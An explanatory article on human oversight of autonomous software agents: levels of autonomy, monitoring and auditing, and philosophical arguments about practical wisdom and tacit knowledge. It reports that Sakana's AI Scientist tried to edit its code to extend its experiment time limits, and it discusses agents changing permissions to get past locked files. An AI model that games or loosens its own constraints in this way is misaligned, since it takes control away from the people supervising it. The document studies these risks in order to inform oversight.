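# Human oversight of autonomous software agents: practical wisdom, tacit knowledge and run-time correction

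## What human oversight of a software agent involves

A software agent is a program that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as files, browsers and databases. In most agents today, a large language model interprets the request and writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out. Like a chatbot, an agent can answer a question about a folder, but it can also open the folder and delete its contents. Human oversight means supervising such a program so that people notice its failures and can deal with them.

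Lawmakers and vendors both rely on human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight as a main safeguard. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were always in control. Whether a user is in control depends on what the agent does between the request and the result.

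### From goal to result

Suppose an office manager types, "Clear the old files out of the team's shared folder." This states the goal but leaves much unspecified.

The agent first has to interpret the manager's instruction. "Old" could mean created long ago, unedited for a year or unopened for a year, and each meaning covers different files. For example, a price list that nobody has edited since 2022 may be the one document everybody opens on Mondays. "Clear" could mean delete or move to an archive. The manager did not mention subfolders or the files that another team keeps there. The agent has to settle these points, and it may do so without telling her.

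Next the agent writes a plan: list every file with the date of its last edit, select those last edited more than twelve months ago, delete them, and report back. The agent, not the manager, chose the twelve-month cutoff and decided to skip the backup.

Then the agent starts calling tools. Some files in the folder are locked, and a server move last spring reset the dates on half the others. The agent can skip a locked file, stop and ask, or change the permissions and carry on, and it may revise the rest of its plan based on what it finds. The result is a message that it has removed 412 files and freed three gigabytes. The message is accurate, but it omits that one of those files was the signed lease.

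In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe the same sequence and use a distinction between actions and discretion to explain why agents are harder to supervise than older automation. People have long delegated actions to machines, such as inflating an airbag or finding a route. The user of an agent also delegates discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. In the folder example, most of the discretion lies in the interpretation and the plan, but an agent that changes course at a locked file is also using discretion during the action. A supervisor therefore has to check both whether the tools ran without error and whether the model directed the right actions.

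Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the distance between what a person asks for and what the agent does. Failures can arise between goal and plan or between plan and execution. If the agent takes "old" to mean "unedited", the plan is wrong before anything runs. A sound plan can still go wrong in execution if the dates are false. They cite a 2024 case involving The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. Testers had set time limits on its experiments and wanted it to make experiments that overran run faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

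Passi and Singh expect that better agents will fail less often but will not close the gap. They support this forecast more with argument than with measurement, but the folder example suggests why it is plausible. If nothing in the message or the files shows that the manager still needs the lease, a more skilful agent can only make a better guess.

### Before, during and after the run

People can work on the gap at different times, and Passi and Singh sort oversight into three practices accordingly.

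Steering happens before the run and consists of configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as restricting the agent to one folder, forbidding permanent deletion, or capping the number of tool calls. Guidance includes telling the agent to keep contracts, or going over its plan with it before it starts. Steering prevents errors that somebody has foreseen, but foreseeing them takes effort. If the manager gives too little guidance, the agent has to guess, but giving enough to rule out guessing would take her about as much effort as sorting the folder herself.

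Monitoring happens during the run. The manager watches the agent's actions, checks intermediate results such as the list of files it is going to delete, and stops the agent if the list looks wrong. She can still save the lease at this stage. But she has to pick out what matters from a stream of actions while the agent keeps working, and it may no longer be following the plan she read at the start.

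Auditing comes afterwards, when she reviews the result and the record of how the agent reached it, and repairs what she can. She can restore deleted files if they went to a recycle bin; otherwise she can only find out what she has lost. The records are also long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to work out which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Asking the agent to explain itself instead is risky because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong.

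For any of this to work, Passi and Singh argue, the person needs four things:

- Knowledge: a realistic idea of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its settings change.
- Observation: a view of the steps, assumptions and tool calls as well as the output, in a form the person can interpret.
- Control: the means to direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's access or forbidding certain actions.
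- Intervention: the chance to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors pile up.

Intervention depends on the other parts of oversight. A manager who doesn't know that the dates are false has no reason to press the pause button. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided intervention and some control but neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Users of such systems risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

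The four conditions form a framework based on earlier writing on oversight and on fieldwork that included a computational biology laboratory. Readers can use it to examine a claim that "a human oversees the system" by asking what that human can know, see and change. It does not measure how much each condition contributes, or how much of one can make up for a lack of another.

### In, on and out of the loop

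People usually express that claim in terms of loops. With a human in the loop, the agent stops at set points and waits for a person before continuing. For example, it shows the manager its list and deletes nothing until she agrees. With a human on the loop, the agent continues unless someone monitoring it steps in. If the manager is at lunch when the list appears, the first agent will still be waiting when she returns, while the second will have finished deleting.

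"Out of the loop" means that no person takes part in the decision while the agent works. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) presents a five-level scale that places the boundary of this category between a system that runs by itself but reports its progress, so that a person can intervene at any time, and a system that decides and executes everything.

The phrase has a second sense in research on automation, and the two are easy to confuse. There, an operator is "out of the loop" when she has lost track of what the system is doing, whatever her formal position. Somebody may hold the power to stop an agent and no longer understand the situation well enough to use it. Mitchell and colleagues have this sense in view when they argue that agents push people out: long stretches of passive watching wear down the awareness that a sudden intervention demands. (Passi is an author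 of both works, so their agreement does not amount to independent confirmation.)

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that trains the model. A user who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may be doing all three at once, with very little information to guide them.

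### Scales of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person's input. Engineers were grading it by degree long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. They proposed ten levels of automation, from none to full, at a time when many people spoke of a system as either automated or not.

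At level 1 of the scale the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lays out all the options, and by level 4 it suggests only one. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for oversight. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, which puts the human in the loop. At level 6 the human is on the loop, because the computer acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs her, at level 8 it informs her only if she asks, at level 9 it informs her only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores her.

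*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which reprints the scale, objects that a single line from human control to computer control covers only the cases where more automation must mean less human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) had already refined the scale by separating four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation can differ between these stages, which a single number cannot show. The manager of the shared folder, for example, could let the agent list and date every file without her help and propose which ones look obsolete, but keep the deletion for herself.

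*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role that remains for the user. The paper takes one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, through all five levels while the model, tools and computer stay the same.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
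|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | Direct everything; the agent acts only on command or with approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share while the user works on theirs | Edit the plan and the output, and take over at any moment |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and works for long stretches, and asks the user about direction and sources | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, often without a way to take over |
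| 4. Approver | Shows its plan without seeking comments, and stops only for obstacles such as passwords or for a sign-off | Supply what is missing, approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | Plans, analyses and writes the whole report | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent consults the user at both. In the worked example, the level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas the level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. With the shared folder, a level 3 agent would ask the manager what she counts as old, while a level 4 agent would settle on twelve months and ask her to confirm the deletion. She has a say both times, but the level 4 agent has already made the important decision about what counts as old, and she may not realise it.

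*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. However, an agent's level can be a misleading guide to its risk, for a reason Feng and colleagues themselves give. A level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve" pose similar risks if the click is a formality.

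### Why autonomy is not capability

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision developers make about how far an agent should run without its user, rather than as a result of the agent's ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on an easy job. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without anyone checking it.

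Other writers use the word "autonomy" differently. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, higher levels of autonomy become available as capabilities advance in the "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) scale by Morris and colleagues. That scale also names its levels after the AI's role, so its "consultant" is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the person. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes autonomy a kind of capability by defining it as a performance frontier, roughly how complex a task can become before the agent stops succeeding at it.

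Both quantities are worth measuring, but for different purposes. The frontier gives a manager some idea of whether the agent could clear the folder unaided, but not whether it will check with her first, which depends on how somebody built and configured it. Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy does not fully separate the two. They would run an agent on test tasks with no help, add user involvement round by round until it passes a set threshold, and base its level on the least involvement it needed. An agent of unchanged design could then rate as level 5 on easy tasks and level 3 on hard ones, so the measured level would depend partly on capability. The distinction still holds as a statement about design, because people can keep supervising a capable agent, and removing the checkpoints is a choice.

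### The claim under test

Whether that choice is wise depends on what the checkpoints are for. One long-standing answer is that they let people contribute something no instruction contains, and the argument for it relies on a few terms.

Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. A manager with practical wisdom keeps a three-year-old file because a colleague in a dispute with a supplier may need it, even though no rule about old files covers disputes.

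Tacit knowledge is what people know and use but have not stated, or cannot state, in words or rules. For example, everyone on a team may know that the folder called "misc" holds the only good copy of the budget, though nobody has written it down.

A value structure is the set of goals, priorities, limits and trade-offs an agent uses to rank its options. In the shared folder, it determines how much free space is worth the risk of deleting something a person still needs.

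The argument for keeping agents closely coupled with people starts from the premise that nobody can fully specify good judgement beforehand, because it draws on practical wisdom and tacit knowledge. People must therefore re-evaluate the agent's actions, or the values it is following, while it is working. This takes more effort as autonomy grows, since a person who has been less involved has more to catch up on before she can judge well.

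Each link in the argument could fail separately. The first fails if a good enough model can infer what the user left unsaid. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences in advance and that reviewing outputs alone misses errors, so somebody has to assess the work as it happens. But judgement can often wait until the agent has finished if every action is reversible, as with a recycle bin. The third link could fail because a more autonomous agent interrupts people less, so the total time and effort that people and agents spend on informing, waiting for, checking and correcting one another might fall even as each check becomes harder. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that, on material too complex for the user to follow, her intervention may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone, which would undermine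 the whole argument.

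## The argument that practical wisdom requires a human close by

The case for keeping a person near a working agent draws on ideas much older than software. It runs like this:

1. Acting well requires seeing what matters in the particular case.
2. Nobody can reduce that ability to rules.
3. People acquire it through experience and good character.
4. Software agents at best approximate it.
5. Agents therefore need close coupling with people who have it.

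The claims about people come from Aristotle and his modern readers, and philosophers of AI added the claim about machines. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the people nearby have practical wisdom, they can apply it to the agent's work, and no looser form of oversight would work as well.

### Seeing what a case requires

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. For example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to do so.

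Deliberation can therefore go wrong in two ways. A person may not know that heavy water is bad, or he may know it and not realise that the water in front of him is heavy. Similarly, an agent working in the office manager's shared folder may have no principle about keeping signed contracts, or it may have the principle and not recognise that "scan_0047" is a signed lease. Better instructions can supply a missing principle, but they do little to help the agent recognise the lease.

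Aristotle compares this recognition to seeing that a figure is a triangle. In Book V of the same work, he makes a similar point about law. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, and some cases do not fit them. In those cases a judge exercises equity, which means correcting the law by asking what the lawmaker would have decided if he had been present.

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) develops the comparison with perception. A kind person, on his account, is reliably sensitive to what situations require. This takes more than gentleness towards other people's feelings, because sometimes the fact that matters is that somebody has a right. An agent could fail in this way by keeping an old personnel file because a colleague is attached to it, when the former employee has a right to have it deleted.

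McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When a situation calls for courage, the courageous person sees the danger as no reason at all against acting, because the reason to act has "silenced" it, in McDowell's term. This is hard to reproduce in a value structure that works by trade-offs. An agent that gives the lease a high weight would still delete it for a large enough gain in free space. A designer can add an absolute limit, but she has to foresee where limits belong.

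### Where rules run out

McDowell argues mainly against the idea that good conduct works like a deduction, in which the right action follows from two premises, a general principle and a fact about the situation. If that were so, a person could write down the principles and give them to a machine.

He replies that no code would be good enough. However subtle the code was, its own author would meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. He supports this by appealing to what any adult's moral outlook is like and to Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. These appeals make his claim plausible but do not prove it.

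McDowell attacks the assumption that conduct can be rational only if a statable principle guides it. Some readers will share that assumption because rational conduct has to be consistent, and consistency seems to need a formula. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who is adding 2 each time writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the intended rule and a different one. So even in arithmetic, where a formula exists, the evidence doesn't show that a mental mechanism reliably produces the right answers.

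The claim is most convincing against rules that dictate a verdict. Other rules only name a consideration. For example, a signature is a reason not to delete a file, and so is the fact that somebody opened it last week. People can write down many rules of this kind, and the rules stay true even when other considerations count for more. But nobody has written down how much each consideration counts in a particular case.

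Some strict rules also work well because they avoid the need for judgement. If the manager forbids permanent deletion, she loses some disk space, but the agent no longer has to know which file is the lease. Even firm believers in judgement that can't be codified see a use for rules. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) want institutional rules to act as a check on military commanders' snap judgements.

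### Learning without rules

Wood and Rebera nevertheless think that people differ from machines because the human capacity to appreciate a situation cannot be codified. They reason that if it could be, developers could code it into the systems, and probably would.

This argument assumes that a machine can gain an ability only through explicit coding, but an ability that can't be codified may still be learnable. Language models gain their abilities through training, which adjusts a very large set of numerical weights to fit examples, and nobody can read the result as a list of principles. A computer does run the model by a fixed procedure, but that is compatible with McDowell's claim that a person could not state her outlook as principles and derive her verdicts from them. Aristotle's account of how people become wise also describes learning without rules. He writes that older people see rightly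 because "experience has given them an eye".

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons make a separate argument against training. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a system trained on many praiseworthy decisions could behave like a person with good habits, even in new situations. They call this "nice teenager" morality. A nice teenager wants to do the right thing but cannot always tell what it is.

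Groff and Symons think such a system could not rank values that conflict. Suppose someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then gets a chance to hear a band he has always wanted to see, which means staying away overnight. A teenager may insist that he keep his promise, while some adults would forgive him for going. In medicine, respect for the individual patient can similarly conflict with fairness across a population. Groff and Symons write that a model could learn each principle from examples, but they ask how it would learn which one to apply. If it learned this from a third set of examples, the ranking they taught might itself need to be ranked.

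This regress would apply to people too, since nobody could choose between two principles if doing so always required a third. On McDowell's account, people avoid it because they see which consideration matters without consulting a principle, and whether training can produce something similar is the point in dispute. Training examples also don't have to be sorted by principle. A story in which someone breaks a small promise for a good reason already shows one consideration outweighing another.

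Groff and Symons also rely on the limits of Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot from the AI company DeepMind that could not decide which of its rules to follow when they conflicted. Current models will rank the concert against the geraniums and give reasons. Researchers can test whether these rankings are better than arbitrary.

The deeper part of the case is metaphysical. Groff and Symons hold that practical wisdom is a power, and that no regular pattern, even a probabilistic one, can describe how it is exercised. If they are right, a machine that works by learned regularities cannot have practical wisdom, however well it behaves. They accept that Kantians and utilitarians, who do not share Aristotle's picture, will find little of this conclusive.

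For oversight, though, behaviour matters more than metaphysics. Groff and Symons write that practical wisdom, treated as a regularity in behaviour, amounts only to reliably identifying the correct course of action. They object that this description captures too little, but it describes exactly what the manager wants from her agent. An agent with that reliability would protect her lease just as well even if it lacked the power.

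This distinction also helps in assessing "artificial phronesis", a term the philosopher John Sullins uses. Groff and Symons describe it as a set of methods meant to program a capacity for practical wisdom into a machine, and they object that no string of code works the way phronesis does. This objection counts against anyone who claims to have reproduced human wisdom, but it is much weaker against an engineer who wants a functional equivalent, since two things can do the same job by different means.

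### Comparing models' moral judgements with people's

If reliability is the test, experiments should help. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. They were then asked which evaluations came from a computer and guessed better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers were noticeably good.

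Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported a less flattering result in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they favoured inaction more strongly when costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule.

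A follow-up with 474 participants found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases mainly to that step.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can write a moral explanation that readers admire and still reach a verdict that depends on phrasing. The second finding counts against the claim that these models consistently recognise what matters, although people are also subject to framing effects.

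Neither study tested whether models can notice which facts matter, which Aristotle thought was the hardest part. The writer of a dilemma has already picked out the relevant facts, so the respondent only has to judge them. An agent working in a shared folder gets hundreds of file names and has to notice that one of them matters. The studies did not have models work with tools, over a long run, or in an office with unwritten customs. High ratings also show only that readers approve of an answer, which may still be wrong, and newer models may do better or worse. The experiments therefore leave the premise about agents mostly open.

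Wood and Rebera give a military example of the noticing problem. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a legitimate target but miss that he is bathing, a detail that has made real soldiers hesitate to shoot. They argue that nobody could train a target-identification system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. Their argument is persuasive for a narrow image classifier. A general model might well mention the bathing if asked to describe the scene, but that wouldn't show that the bathing would affect its decision.

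### Character, experience and a stake

Aristotle would not accept reliability alone as practical wisdom. He distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. Cleverness is admirable when the goal is good and "mere smartness" when it is bad. Practical wisdom also requires recognizing the right goal. Because wicked people are mistaken about where action should start, he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

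Even when the user supplies the goal, cleverness is only part of what an agent needs, because choices about means repeatedly involve choices about ends. In the folder example, when the agent decided that "old" meant unedited for twelve months, it also decided what was worth keeping. An agent that cares about the wrong things will make such choices badly even when its instructions are harmless.

Even so, Aristotle requires goodness partly for reasons that concern the person who acts. He considers the objection that people without practical wisdom could obey those who have it, as patients follow a doctor without studying medicine. He replies, in part, that a good person must choose good acts for their own sake. A manager who wants a tidy folder does not need her agent to be good in this sense. Obedience might be enough for her, as long as the agent can tell when it needs to ask.

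Lack of experience is a more practical obstacle. Aristotle observed that young people become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom requires familiarity with particulars, which takes time. A language model has an enormous written record of other people's experience and none of its own. That record surely helps, since Aristotle also advised people to listen to the experienced even when they offer no proof. But very little of it concerns this office, and the knowledge that would save the lease may never have been written down.

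A model also has no stake in the result. It loses nothing if the landlord produces a different version of the lease next year. A stake can make people careful, but courts disqualify judges who have one, and Aristotle warned that pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do. Software can check a list twice without having a stake. The lack of one therefore seems to matter less for how good a judgement is than for who can answer for it.

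### Wisdom in parts

The premise that agents lack wisdom is easier to test if wisdom has components. Karlan and Allen's *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (2022) emphasises two: breadth of knowledge, understanding and skill, and awareness of one's own limits and those of the environment. They take no position on how much morality belongs in the concept. On their account, a person can be wise about one domain and foolish about another, and training can improve each component.

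The argument opens with a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle outside a crosswalk. The car's neural network had processed more driving images than a human driver could see in a lifetime, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The car had been driving well, the employee had mostly been looking at her phone, and she reacted too late.

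The crash supports the worry that machines miss unusual details, but it also counts against the inference that having a person nearby fixes the problem. Karlan and Allen conclude that people should cultivate practical wisdom in end users and at every stage of design, and that engineers should build as much wise design as they can into the machines.

*Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (Johnson et al., 2024) goes further and considers building wisdom into machines. Johnson and colleagues treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone cannot solve. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem directly, while metacognitive ones manage a person's own thinking, for example by recognising the limits of one's knowledge, taking other perspectives and adapting to context. They think AI is weakest at metacognition, and that improving it would make systems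 safer and more dependable in unfamiliar settings. The paper sets out a research programme and does not show that anyone has built a wise machine. If the programme succeeded, the folder agent would detect its uncertainty about what "old" meant, which would remove much of the reason for watching it closely.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is unusual in relying mainly on the model's judgement. It explains values and reasons and includes only a short list of absolute prohibitions, partly because rules fail in situations that their writers did not anticipate, a concern similar to McDowell's.

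Yet the same document generally puts safety above the model's other ethical judgements when they conflict. Safety here mainly means not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI during the current period. The model may disagree openly or decline to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who correct it.

Anthropic wants people to be able to override a model even though it trusts the model's judgement, which may seem inconsistent. Its reason is that training is imperfect. A model could have mistaken values without being aware of it, and people cannot yet verify whether its judgement deserves more trust. Anthropic accepts that this policy will lead to worse results when the model is right and its overseers are wrong. This argument for oversight applies even to a wise agent, as long as nobody can tell that it is wise.

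### The people nearby

The conclusion requires people who have practical wisdom, which Aristotle did not think was common. Groff and Symons note that moral deliberation is hard even for adults when they are busy or distracted, as many people who supervise software are.

Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a finite resource. A veteran uses less of it on a decision than a novice does. Fatigue and stress drain it, and rest restores it, so they note that a nap is sometimes the sound operational choice. They conclude that a commander should not default to opaque systems, whose workings users cannot inspect. She should consider using one when she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for present and coming decisions, and when transparent systems and colleagues cannot relieve her.

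They illustrate the rule with an imaginary meter that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated correctly should end the day close to 0, and if she has plenty left, she delegated too soon. The meter is a metaphor with no unit of measurement, and the advice is dangerous if taken literally, because a commander who is close to 0 in the evening has little left when the system she deployed misbehaves. Still, if every approval draws on the same limited stock of judgement, close coupling has a problem, because an agent that asks about everything uses up the judgement it relies on.

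Wood and Rebera also suggest that, besides contributing moral insight, an operator can get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, learning the small signs that it is near the limit of its abilities. This takes sustained contact, which favours coupling. The system must also stay the same long enough for the operator to learn these signs, and Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers may retrain some systems within weeks or months.

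Coupling may also affect how many people become wise. If people become wise by making judgements, handing those judgements to machines takes away their practice. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raise this concern, which would remain even if the machines worked perfectly. Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, replies that the right division of work could have the opposite effect. Machines would take over tiring lower-level tasks, while people would keep the final moral authority and could learn from each disagreement with the machines.

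Both predictions depend on what people do with the decisions they keep. A manager gets some practice by asking herself why the agent proposed deleting a file, but none by just clicking "approve" forty times. Experiments on reviewers are needed to establish whether they lose skill.

### Control without a premise about wisdom

Some arguments for human control make no claim about who judges better. One concerns responsibility. Wood and Rebera hold that a machine can take over the functions of a human role but never its responsibility, which people may redistribute among themselves but cannot eliminate. Yang reaches a similar view through two conditions that Aristotle's ethics places on responsible agents. A very advanced machine might meet the condition of control, because it could deliberate about means and ends. It would fail the condition of knowledge, because it lacks moral perception. (On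 this second point Yang does rely on a premise about wisdom.)

A person who is responsible for an agent has a reason to keep authority over it, but she does not have to watch every step. A manager can answer for choosing the agent, limiting its access and checking its work. Without real power over the result, she would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

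The other argument concerns risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems into five levels by how much a model controls what the program does. At the first level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model selects between paths. At the third, it selects a tool and how to use it, and at the fourth, it determines which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. Below the fifth level, developers still decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders.

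The authors reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and listed 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. They then considered how rising autonomy affects each value. They found increasing risk for safety, security and privacy, and both risks and benefits for efficiency, assistance and some others. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

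The argument is structured but includes no measurement of accident rates. It is convincing that risk rises with autonomy, since errors can build up over several steps and wider access increases the damage an error can do. It is less clear about which agents the ban covers. The text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", while the table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. Agents that write a short script to sort some files are now common, and whether the ban covers them depends on how tightly someone has confined them.

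Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments against such systems, from existential threat to inherited bias, and collect 15 pieces of recent evidence of misaligned values and other risks. By their definition, an agent that writes scripts all day for a goal its user gave it is not fully autonomous. The two papers agree on the need for human oversight, but their proposed bans would cover somewhat different systems.

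Neither argument from risk requires the supervisor to be wise. A spending limit or a switch that cuts the agent's access works whoever controls it. But a person still has to decide when to use the switch, and that takes judgement. Mitchell and colleagues end their 2025 paper with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America. People compared separate warning systems and found the error. They conclude that human judgement and understanding of context remain essential, particularly when the stakes are high. Their account of how people would use control depends on this claim, although their case for keeping control does not.

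### When the judgement has to arrive

The premises do not establish when the human must be involved, although "close coupling" suggests a person who watches while the agent works. Wood and Rebera think judgement matters most before the run, when somebody decides whether to deploy the system and within what limits of place and time. Karlan and Allen would start even earlier, with the designers. Aristotle's equitable judge normally acts after the deed, when the general law has turned out not to fit it.

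Some particulars appear only during the run, which favours exercising judgement then. The manager could not have warned the agent about false dates that she had not discovered. Even so, the lease requires someone's attention during the run only if nobody identified it beforehand, the agent cannot recognise its own doubt and wait for her, and deletion is permanent. If any one of these conditions does not hold, people can exercise the same practical wisdom at another time.

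## What experts know but do not write down

The office manager could have saved the lease by adding one sentence to her request. Perhaps she did not think of the lease, or perhaps she assumed that anyone would know to keep it. Better instructions could make up for her absence during the run if she just left the lease out, but not if she knew something that she could not have put into words.

### More than people can tell

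*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts the example that the philosopher Michael Polanyi used to introduce tacit knowledge. He observed in 1966 that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how they do it, and he concluded that we know more than we can tell.

However, people can convey such knowledge without stating a rule. Polanyi mentioned that the police showed pictures of many noses, mouths and other features to a witness, who chose the ones that matched until a likeness emerged. A software agent can similarly show the manager twenty file names. She may be unable to define an important file, but she can point to three that are.

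Polanyi also claimed more broadly that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. A map is explicit, but it is useless to someone who cannot match it to the streets. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* uses this claim against a popular view that people keep tacit and explicit knowledge in two separate stores and can move knowledge from one to the other. On Polanyi's view, a company that interviewed all its staff and wrote down every answer would still need readers who knew how to use the answers.

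### Why a rule needs a skilled reader

Gilbert Ryle argued for a similar conclusion in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then following it. His argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that every intelligent action requires the person to consult a rule first.
2. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they can choose an irrelevant rule or misapply the right one.
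3. To do it well, they would have to consult a further rule about choosing and applying rules.
4. The same holds for that rule, so nobody could ever begin to act.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false. To follow the rule "keep contracts" in the shared folder, the agent has to decide what counts as a contract. The manager can add that a contract is a document two parties have signed, but then the agent has to decide whether a signed quotation qualifies. At some point it has to apply a rule correctly without another rule to guide it.

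The regress shows that some competence must work without consulting a rule, but not that only people can have that competence. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly without consulting a rule about how to apply the rules of addition.

Some philosophers also deny that the regress starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of acting is a way to do it, and that people can act on a fact without first contemplating it. Whether or not they are right, adding a rule to an agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will apply it in the right cases.

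### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, divided tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) according to what keeps people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because of their relationships with one another. They may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the other person doesn't know. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

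Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), Collins thought that physics could fully explain how a rider balances, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use the explanation while riding. A fast enough machine could use it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because cyclists and drivers have customs about who gives way, and these differ between cities and change over time. Collins regarded this as the most difficult kind, since nobody knows how to give it to a machine that does not take part in the group's life.

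An agent has several possible sources for each kind:

| Kind, with an example | Training data | Local documents | Watching people work | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational: the good copy of the budget is in "misc" | Only if outsiders have written down the same thing | Often, in old emails or support requests | Often, since access logs show which files people open | Works if somebody thinks of the question; may be the only way to learn a secret |
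| Somatic: seeing at a glance that a plot looks wrong | Yes, with enough labelled examples | Of little use | Yes, from a record of many judgements | Gets a verdict on a case, but rarely a rule |
| Collective: knowing which joke would embarrass the company | Covers general and older customs | Policies and past decisions help | Partly, over a long period | Necessary for new or disputed cases |

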